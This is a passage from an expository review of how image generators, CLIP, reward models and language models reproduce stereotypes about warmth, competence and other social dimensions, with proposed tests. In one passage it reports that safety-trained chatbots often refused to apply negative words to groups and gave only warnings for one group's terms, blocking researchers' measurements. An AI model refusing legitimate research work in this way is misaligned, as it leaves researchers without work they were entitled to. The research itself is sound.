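The fit was also worse for a second list of words, which included more adjectives. Girrbach and colleagues think this is because such words often appear in captions that have nothing to do with people. "Warm" probably describes blankets and weather more often than character, so a generator may learn little from it about who is warm. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white, so it is still unclear whether captions containing "threatening" or "cruel"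 mostly accompany pictures of white people. Researchers could find out by searching the labelled collection for those words.

### How CLIP scores faces

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested how CLIP associates faces with warmth and competence. It used 18,000 synthetic faces in which other researchers had varied one feature at a time. Each of 100 starting faces had six versions, a woman and a man of each race (Asian, Black and white), who otherwise looked as similar as possible. Each version appeared with different ages, expressions, lighting and poses. Ordinary photographs can't separate these influences. If young people smile more in photographs, for example, a program that responds to smiles will seem to favour young people.

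The researchers took trait words from both the stereotype content model and the ABC model. They scored each face by how much better it matched a phrase with the trait word than one without it:

score = similarity to "a photo of a friendly person" − similarity to "a photo of a person"

The subtraction was necessary because CLIP already matched the plain phrase more closely to some groups' faces than to others'. Similarity was highest for Asian women's faces and lowest for Black men's.

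Replacing one person with another of the same race and gender changed the scores most. Expression changed them more than age did, and lighting about as much as age. Smiling generally raised the scores for favourable words and lowered them for unfavourable ones. Lighting and pose moved both kinds of score in the same direction, so they seem to affect how easily CLIP can process a face rather than how kind the face looks.

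Black women had the most extreme scores. Frowning Black women scored lowest of the six groups on seven of the eight sets of trait words. As their smiles grew, their warmth and competence scores rose more steeply than any other group's, and with the broadest smiles they scored highest of all on competence. Black women's warmth scores were lowest in middle age, when white women's were highest. Competence scores fell with age for Black and white women but stayed about the same for men.

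The faces of frowning Black women scored low for both kind words and unkind words such as "dishonest". This pattern is closer to low representativeness than to a link with hostility, so it doesn't quite fit the stereotype of the "angry Black woman". The scores for Asian men are more like a survey stereotype. They were the highest for positive agency and for negative communion, which resembles the "competent but cold" image that Fiske and colleagues describe.

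When Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis with two collections of real photographs, the age pattern for Black women was far less clear. They attribute this to uncontrolled differences in expression and lighting. They tested only one version of CLIP, and they also found small differences in brightness between the synthetic groups that could account for part of the original result.

How much these associations affect a generated picture depends on the system. DALL-E 2 uses the prompt to predict the numbers CLIP would assign to a matching picture, then generates the picture from those numbers, so CLIP's associations between words and faces can directly affect the result. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses only the part of CLIP that processes text, so it has to learn what a friendly person looks like from its own training pictures.

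### Selecting for attractive pictures

Developers select for attractive pictures at two stages, starting with the training data. Stable Diffusion's developers gave it extra training on LAION-Aesthetics, a set of pictures that software predicted people would find attractive. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that pictures were more likely to score above a high threshold on this software if their captions mentioned women, and more likely to score below it if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

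The second stage comes after the main training, when developers tune a generator towards pictures that people prefer. They often use a reward model, a program that predicts those preferences. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants thought all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, including when they were asked to judge only image quality.

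Mannering and colleagues found the same bias in reward models. They edited 40 features of 100 faces, one feature at a time, and checked how the models' scores changed. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five models trained on human preferences, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. In one of them, PickScore, youth came second at 0.56. Generators guided by such models produced younger and more feminine faces, and sometimes produced attractive faces when the prompt asked for an unattractive one.

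Tuning helps to explain why young adults are so common in generated pictures, but not, by itself, why kind words produce younger people than unkind ones. If tuning made everyone younger to the same degree, the age gap between "likable" and "unpleasant" people would stay the same. The halo effect, people's tendency to credit good-looking people with other good qualities, could create that gap. Mannering and colleagues cite a study by Doh and colleagues in which Stable Diffusion 2 associated attractiveness with trustworthiness and intelligence. If "likable" makes a face more attractive, and attractive faces are usually young, the word will produce young people even though survey respondents rate older people as warmer. The generator would then be following a human stereotype about beauty instead of the one about age.

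Reward models affect race differently. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested them with prompts that included warmth and competence words. Two, HPS and ImageReward, generally scored white people highest. A third, VQAScore, scored white people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. The researchers also used reward models to adjust generated pictures, with prompts that didn't mention race. After adjustment with HPS or ImageReward, software classified as white more than 80 percent of the people who had originally looked Black.

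Neither a general preference for white faces nor tuning with VQAScore explains why hostile trait words have produced lighter skin than kind ones. A general preference would affect kind and hostile words alike. VQAScore's pattern matches the survey ratings, so using it to tune a generator should produce more Black people for hostile words.

The evidence on reward models isn't entirely consistent. Mannering and colleagues found a shift towards feminine faces, but in the other study, adjusting pictures with ImageReward turned more than 39 percent of women into men. That study's prompts may explain the difference, since they included jobs such as hospital doctor, and reward models gave higher scores to people whose gender was typical of the job. Researchers also disagree about whether reward models favour particular groups. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic biases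 from human ratings through reward models to video generators. The title of *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four scoring programs including PickScore and ImageReward, states the opposite conclusion.

### When a language model interprets the prompt

Many newer generators use a language model to process the prompt. Its developers give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally don't see. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied how using a language model this way affects the people in the pictures. They used 1,024 prompts based on 256 occupations to test eight generators, four of which processed prompts with a language model.

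A language model expanded some of the prompts, often adding details that nobody had requested. It turned "a home health aide" into a woman in her late 40s, "a credit analyst" into a woman in her late 20s, and "an agricultural scientist" into a middle-aged man with a beard and glasses.

Some systems pass the language model's internal numbers straight to the part that draws, instead of writing out a longer prompt. To see what those numbers contained, Park and colleagues had the language model turn them back into text. The text often mentioned gender, and sometimes age or ethnicity, although the original prompts had not. Its demographic details matched the finished pictures 64 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would match by chance, which would be 50 percent if gender were the only detail and both genders were equally common.

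The system prompts don't mention demographic groups. Qwen-Image's, for example, calls for details such as colour, shape, size and texture. This may lead a language model to fill in a person's appearance too.

Park and colleagues also tested a remedy called FairPro, in which the language model identifies stereotypes that a particular prompt might trigger, then writes a new system prompt to avoid them while keeping anything the user specified. The table shows how uneven the mix of people was for plain occupation prompts, from 0 (an even mix) to 1 (the most uneven possible).

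| Method | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Same fairness instruction for every prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt instead | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

FairPro reduced the imbalance most, but the mix remained far from even. It increased processing time by 5 percent in Qwen-Image and 23 percent in SANA, where the pictures also matched the prompts slightly less well. A fixed fairness instruction made the imbalance slightly worse in both systems.

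Removing the system prompt lowered the scores by only about 0.01, so the prompt explains little of the imbalance. The four generators with language models produced less even mixes on average, but they also differ from the others in many other ways. The ranking also depends partly on the labeler. When GPT-4o labeled the pictures, FLUX.1 Kontext, which doesn't use a language model, scored 0.886, compared with 0.859 for SANA.

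The study tested occupations, so it doesn't show what happens with the prompt "a friendly person". In principle, a language model could add a stereotype or remove one. It learns from text in which people state opinions about groups outright, but its developers may have trained it not to repeat them.

### Uneven correction

Developers' diversity measures can weaken a stereotype, but they can't reverse it if they apply equally to every word. Suppose darker-skinned people make up 20 percent of the people a generator draws for "kind" and 30 percent for "cruel". A measure that replaces half the people in each set with a group that is half darker-skinned changes these shares to 35 and 40 percent. The gap shrinks, but "cruel" still produces more darker-skinned people. If the measure applies only to "kind", the shares become 35 and 30 percent, and the order reverses.

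Kwon and colleagues suggested the uneven-correction hypothesis to explain their results with words such as "cruel" and "kind". Showing a Black face for "a cruel person" would embarrass a company, so real systems may include minorities for neutral and flattering words but show white men for insulting ones.

Some of the 2022 results also fit this explanation. DALL-E 2, whose developers had announced a diversity measure, drew lighter skin for unkind words than for kind ones, while Midjourney showed no significant difference. Fraser and colleagues note that DALL-E 2 had fewer extreme disparities in skin colour than the other two systems.

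The same reversal in Stable Diffusion 1.5 remains the main evidence against the hypothesis, because the model's developers had decided against filtering prompts and pictures. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Fraser and colleagues used the model through an online service, DreamStudio, which could have changed their prompts, although they report no sign of this.

The white faces could also be the systems' default, or reflect the kind of villain that "cruel" brings to mind. Or people may have made the correction before any generator existed. An advertiser may choose a varied group of models to illustrate kindness, and a photo agency may avoid labelling a Black person "cruel". A generator could then learn the uneven pattern from its training data. This is speculation, but it would explain why Stable Diffusion showed the pattern without any correction by its developers.

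A company could test the hypothesis by running the same generator with and without its corrections, including both tuning and prompt rewriting. If D again stands for the odds that a prompt produces a darker-skinned person, the quantity to measure is:

(D for "kind" ÷ D for "cruel") with corrections ÷ (D for "kind" ÷ D for "cruel") without them

Suppose that without corrections, 10 percent of the people generated for "kind" and 15 percent of those generated for "cruel" have darker skin, and that corrections raise the first figure to 50 percent but leave the second unchanged. The odds of darker skin rise ninefold for "kind" and stay the same for "cruel", so the result is 9. A result near 1 would mean that corrections had not changed the gap between the two words, and that the gap came from the training data or the original model.

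Testing neutral prompts would help too. If companies correct the results for every prompt except insults, "a person" and "a tall person" should produce about as varied a mix of people as "a kind person". If only "a kind person" produces a varied mix, the explanation more likely involves kindness.

Outside researchers can run part of this test on generators whose developers have released both an original and a tuned version, but not on most commercial products, which don't let users switch the corrections off.

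### Warmth as a smile

The uneven-correction hypothesis doesn't explain why "competent" produced many more men in the 2025 experiment while "warm" left the mix of women and men almost unchanged. One possible explanation is that a generator can show warmth by adding a smile, without changing the person. Competence has no equally obvious expression, so the generator may show it with a suit, an office or a different kind of person. This explanation is an inference from several studies, not an established finding.

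The results for CLIP support the first part of this idea, since a smile affected its scores more than a change of age did. They may also help explain why hostile words often produce men. Smiling less made men's faces a better match for unkind words such as "dishonest", but not the faces of Black or Asian women. If a generator has similar associations, a frown may be enough to make a man's face fit a hostile word, but not a woman's.

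However, asking for a smile may change who appears. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had one model describe the emotion in a photograph and then had Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw a new picture from the description. The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, but for happy faces in one of their two datasets, the share of women among people labelled as women or men rose from 61 to 94 percent.

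Most of that increase was unrelated to happiness, because the share of women also rose for angry faces, from 34 to 84 percent. For both emotions, the odds that a picture showed a woman rose about elevenfold. Stable Diffusion 3.5 seems to draw mostly women from descriptions of this kind. But the happy pictures were still more likely to show women than the angry ones, with an odds ratio of about 3.2. If the descriptions carried little information about the original person's gender, then happiness itself, compared with anger, made the model more likely to draw a woman.

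This doesn't rule out the smile hypothesis, because two of the three generators in the 2025 experiment probably showed people smiling even when the prompt didn't include the word "warm".

Researchers could test this by keeping the facial expression fixed. They would compare images from the prompts "a warm person with a neutral expression" and "a person with a neutral expression", and check that the people in them aren't smiling. If the generator normally shows warmth by adding a smile, ruling out smiles should make the word "warm" raise the share of women more than it does in the ordinary prompt. If the share still doesn't change, the generator probably has no strong link between women and the word "warm".

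## Would a theory with more dimensions predict better?

When DALL-E 2 drew people for 63 personality words, it showed at least as many women as men for "affectionate" but only men for "moral." Both words count as warmth in the stereotype content model, so no single rating of women's warmth could have predicted both results. The generator may have learned the wrong stereotypes, but the theory may also be too coarse, since many psychologists would put these two words on separate dimensions.

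### Splitting warmth and competence

Critics of the two-dimensional theory divide warmth into sociability, which concerns a person's manner, and morality, which concerns their intentions. A con artist, for example, may be friendly but dishonest. They also divide competence into ability and assertiveness. A shy mathematician has plenty of ability but little assertiveness.

Abele and colleagues call these four subdivisions facets, and report that they were distinct in studies in English, French, German, Polish and Chinese. Morality usually counts for more than sociability in overall impressions of a person. The warmth scale of Fiske and colleagues mixes the two, since "friendly" describes sociability and "trustworthy" describes morality. Their competence scale also combines two facets, since it includes both "confident" and "capable". If a group scored high on one facet and low on the other,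 the scale's average would not show the difference.

### What people say about groups in their own words

Rating scales also can't detect a stereotype that nobody thought to ask about. So Nicolas, Fiske (who co-created the stereotype content model) and colleagues let people describe groups in their own words. In their first study, 400 Americans each saw six groups from a list of 43 and listed six characteristics for each group. The researchers sorted the answers with dictionaries, which are lists of words on a particular topic.

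The four facets were the most common topics. Morality accounted for 18.5 percent of the answers, sociability for 16.2, ability for 15.7 and assertiveness for 14.1. But people also mentioned emotions (9.3 percent), status (9.0), appearance (7.0) and health (4.8), among other things. The facets of warmth also differed in tone, with words about morality negative on average and words about sociability close to neutral.

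The researchers call the resulting theory the spontaneous stereotype content model. Its extra dimensions helped predict some decisions about groups. For instance, stereotypes about health helped predict which groups people would put first when guaranteeing access to healthcare. A dimension may therefore matter most when the task involves it, so appearance may matter more in a picture than in a survey.

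### The case for keeping two

Abele and colleagues, who represent five rival models, argue that two broad dimensions, vertical ("getting ahead") and horizontal ("getting along"), still organise most evaluation. They give each dimension two facets, which researchers can combine or measure separately, depending on their question. One reason for grouping morality with sociability is that ratings of the two correlate slightly more strongly with each other than either does with competence.

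Proponents of four of the models accepted this arrangement. Proponents of the ABC model did not, because most of the studies that found two dimensions had never measured power, status or beliefs. A review, *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, lists six commonly used dimensions: the four facets, status and beliefs. Proponents of the five models have also measured their dimensions with very different sets of words, which *Ability, Assertiveness, Morality, and Friendliness* (2025) describes as a challenge to their agreement.

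Two dimensions are probably enough for many purposes, as their defenders argue. But the defenders also allow for separate facets when a question requires them, and the contrast between "affectionate" and "moral" suggests that generated pictures may be such a case.

### Fourteen topics in language models

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) tested the richer theory on language models in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 for 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with a group. They used 1,366 terms for 87 groups, such as "millionaire" for rich people, and sorted the answers with dictionaries for 14 topics. The table shows the percentage of answers about the most common topics, with human answers from the earlier research for comparison. One answer can count towards several topics.

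| Topic | People | ChatGPT | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 17.7 | 20.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| Morality | 15.8 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 24.7 |
| Sociability | 15.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 17.6 |
| Assertiveness | 14.2 | 19.9 | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| Status | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Appearance | 8.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Emotion | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Beliefs | 6.9 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 6.6 |

Warmth and competence alone covered about 54 percent of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63 percent from Llama 3, while all 14 topics together covered between 88 and 94 percent. A longer list of topics is bound to cover more words, so its higher coverage doesn't show that it predicts anything better.

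The number 14 is also partly a choice. When Nicolas and Caliskan used a computer to group ChatGPT's answers by meaning, most statistical criteria favoured either 2 clusters or 59. They used 59 to capture more variety, then matched the clusters to topics that psychologists already recognised. They acknowledge that researchers could merge the topics or divide them further.

In a stricter test, the topics helped to predict how favourably language models rated each group. A single positivity score for the listed words explained 24 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings, and adding the topics raised this to 53 percent. The increase was from 28 to 43 percent in Mixtral and from 29 to 34 percent in Llama 3. Morality correlated with ChatGPT's ratings at 0.24 and sociability at 0.09, which supports separating the two.

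These gains show that a single scale from good to bad is too simple. The simpler model did not include warmth or competence as a separate dimension, so the comparison doesn't show that 14 dimensions predict better than those two.

### More information from the same two dimensions

A theory can also predict better without new dimensions. In their study of ChatGPT and SBERT, Nicolas and Caliskan used only warmth and competence to predict how favourably the models and human respondents rated each group. They started with direction, then added representativeness, which is how much of a group's stereotype concerns each dimension. Finally, they let direction count for more when a dimension was more representative. The table gives the percentage of variation that each version explained.

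| Ratings to predict | Direction only | With representativeness | With both interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own | 14.1 | 20.3 | 31.6 |
| SBERT's own | 11.3 | 16.1 | 33.7 |
| Human, from ChatGPT's stereotypes | 17.1 | 22.7 | 32.2 |
| Human, from SBERT's stereotypes | 2.7 | 13.0 | 16.7 |

The last version explained at least 1.9 times as much as direction alone in every row. This is because how flattering ChatGPT was about a group's competence made a clear difference to the group's overall rating only when ChatGPT mentioned competence often.

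Some of the theory's failures may come from measuring its two dimensions incompletely. A fair comparison should include both kinds of information in the two-dimensional theory before adding a third dimension.

### Do language models follow human ratings more closely?

Language models' answers about groups usually resemble human stereotypes. Across many group names, ChatGPT's stereotypes correlated with human ones at 0.50 for the direction of competence and 0.35 for the direction of warmth. SBERT's correlations were much lower, at 0.18 and 0.12.

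Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, found a similar difference between the dimensions. They had 97 people and three language models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 2) rate women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. The models' rankings correlated strongly with people's rankings on competence and moderately on warmth. People, GPT and Llama all put women highest on warmth and men highest on competence. Gemini differed most from the human pattern, and it tended to rate groups low on one dimension when it rated them high on the other. With only seven groups, though, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to pass the usual significance test.

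Image generators seem to follow the human ratings less closely than text models do, although both do better on competence. The 2022 results for communion and agency contradicted the predictions about as often as they supported them, and in the 2025 experiment only "competent" had the expected effect on gender.

But the text models had an easier task. Their prompts named the group, as a survey does, while the image generators had to choose which group to show. The language models' training data may also have included text about the surveys. When Ostrow and Lopez had the models describe characters and tell stories instead, using prompts that still named the group, the match with human ratings was weaker. Asking for stories about "a friendly person" and counting which groups appear would be closer to the image test.

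Safety training complicates the comparison too. Ostrow and Lopez found that the models rated groups more favourably than people did and often refused to apply negative words to them. In the study of direction and representativeness, ChatGPT gave only warnings for terms meaning Black people, so the researchers had to exclude that group when they correlated ChatGPT's responses with human stereotypes. The image results are most puzzling for this same group.

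A model's stated impressions may also differ from the associations it has learned. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small language models write messages in the style of different users, such as a friendly or a vicious one. When asked for its impression of the user who sent such a message, a model nearly always gave a favourable one and was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier could predict the intended warmth from the model's internal numbers with 80 to 90 percent accuracy, and the intended competence with 75 to 85 percent. Some newer image generators receive a language model's internal numbers directly, so they could pick up associations that don't appear in a chatbot's answers.

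### Which extra dimensions would help with pictures?

Splitting warmth helps explain some of DALL-E 2's results on gender, such as the contrast between "affectionate" and "moral". But "friendly" and "caring" still produced mostly men, so the important difference may be between tenderness and everything else. Splitting competence helps less, because "intelligent", which describes ability, and "decisive", which is closer to assertiveness, both produced only men.

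Race is harder to explain. In the 2022 study, hostility was unexpectedly linked to lighter skin, mostly because of words about morality or danger, such as "dishonest", "untrustworthy" and "threatening". This hints that "trustworthy" and "friendly" produce images of different people. But the 2025 study of ugliness doesn't show a clear split between words about morality, such as "honest" and "selfless", and words about manner, such as "pleasant" and "sweet". "Honest" and "pleasant" produced mostly white people, and the other two did not.

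Treating status as a separate dimension would help predict the effect of the word "poor". Fiske and colleagues' respondents rated Black people as middling in competence but often named them as a low-status group. A theory that inferred the effect of "poor" from competence would therefore predict little change in skin tone. One that used status directly would predict darker skin, which all three generators produced in 2022. Status still wouldn't explain why most of the poor people in the images were men.

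Adding assertiveness as a dimension might help define "threatening". The two-dimensional theory doesn't make clear whether a threatening person should seem competent. In the spontaneous model, "aggressive" is a highly assertive trait, so the model can describe a mugger as immoral and assertive without implying any particular ability. Physical strength might be an even better measure, since research on faces finds that people judge threat partly from dominance.

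Appearance made up only 7 or 8 percent of what people wrote about groups, but every portrait shows it. Nicolas and Caliskan note that researchers could divide appearance into attractiveness, clothing and body. A separate rating for attractiveness could show whether "likable" produced young people because it suggests good looks. A rating for clothing could help explain why "arrogant" produced people in suits.

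Some evidence comes from software that describes pictures rather than generating them. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues (2024) gave such software nearly identical pictures that differed only in the person's race, gender or body. One program, InstructBLIP, wrote its most insulting descriptions mainly for obese people and for old or tattooed men. The researchers' dictionaries distinguished all four facets, but the researchers combined them back into warmth and competence. Lichtenberg and colleagues, who studied generated pictures of disability, likewise put "trustworthy" and "friendly" in the same warmth score.

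### Comparing two dimensions with more

To compare the theories, researchers would need one set of pictures and two sets of predictions. They would generate people for several dozen trait words and for "a person", and measure each group's odds ratio against the baseline. Survey respondents would rate the words and the groups on every dimension. Each theory would then predict the odds ratio with the same formula:

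logarithm of the odds ratio = sum, over all dimensions, of (weight × word's rating × group's rating)

The two-dimensional version would add two products, one for warmth and one for competence. A richer version might use the four facets, status, beliefs, attractiveness and physical strength. Each dimension would have a weight for how strongly a generator responds to it. Researchers would estimate the weights from some of the words, then test which theory better predicts who appears in the images for the remaining words.

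Testing on new words is essential, because extra dimensions can make a theory fit almost any data. A formula with 14 adjustable weights can usually reproduce the odds ratios of 12 groups for a single word exactly, even if those ratios are random.

For example, suppose women score 0.4 points above men on friendliness and 0.1 points above them on morality. Suppose also that "friendly" is rated 1 on friendliness and 0 on morality, that "trustworthy" is rated the opposite way, that all weights are 1, and that 40 percent of the people drawn for "a person" are women. The richer theory then predicts about 50 percent women for "friendly" and 42 percent for "trustworthy", while a theory that averages the facets predicts 46 percent for both. Researchers would need about 700 pictures per word to reliably detect the difference between 50 and 42 percent.

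Suitable words should now be easier to choose. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) cites *Words of Warmth*, which has separate trust and sociability ratings for more than 26,000 English words. Researchers could use it to find words that are high on one and neutral on the other.

The dimensions also overlap, which matters if software rather than people supplies the ratings. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias in Large Vision Language Models* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula to remove the overlap between warmth and competence. Suppose the overlap is 0.5, where 0 means none and 1 means the two are identical, and a description scores 0.6 on warmth and 0.3 on competence. Its adjusted competence is (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.5²), which is zero because all of its apparent competence came from its warmth. Facets of the same dimension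 probably overlap more, so this correction would matter even more for a theory that includes them.

No one appears to have published this comparison for generated images. Fraser and colleagues tested three dimensions on the same pictures, but they judged each dimension separately and did not test whether three predicted better than two. Nicolas and Caliskan list images among the subjects for future work. Someone could make a rough first attempt by collecting ratings of the words in the 63-word study of DALL-E 2, although its 50 pictures per word would reveal only large differences.

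A theory with more dimensions might predict the images better and still describe only the generator, so researchers would also need to know whom people picture. They could give a large sample of people the same prompts and ask for the age, gender and race of the first person who comes to mind. If most people also imagine a white man when they read "a cruel person", the generator has reproduced a human stereotype that the group ratings missed. If they imagine someone else, the error comes from the generator, and adding dimensions to a theory of human stereotypes won't correct it.
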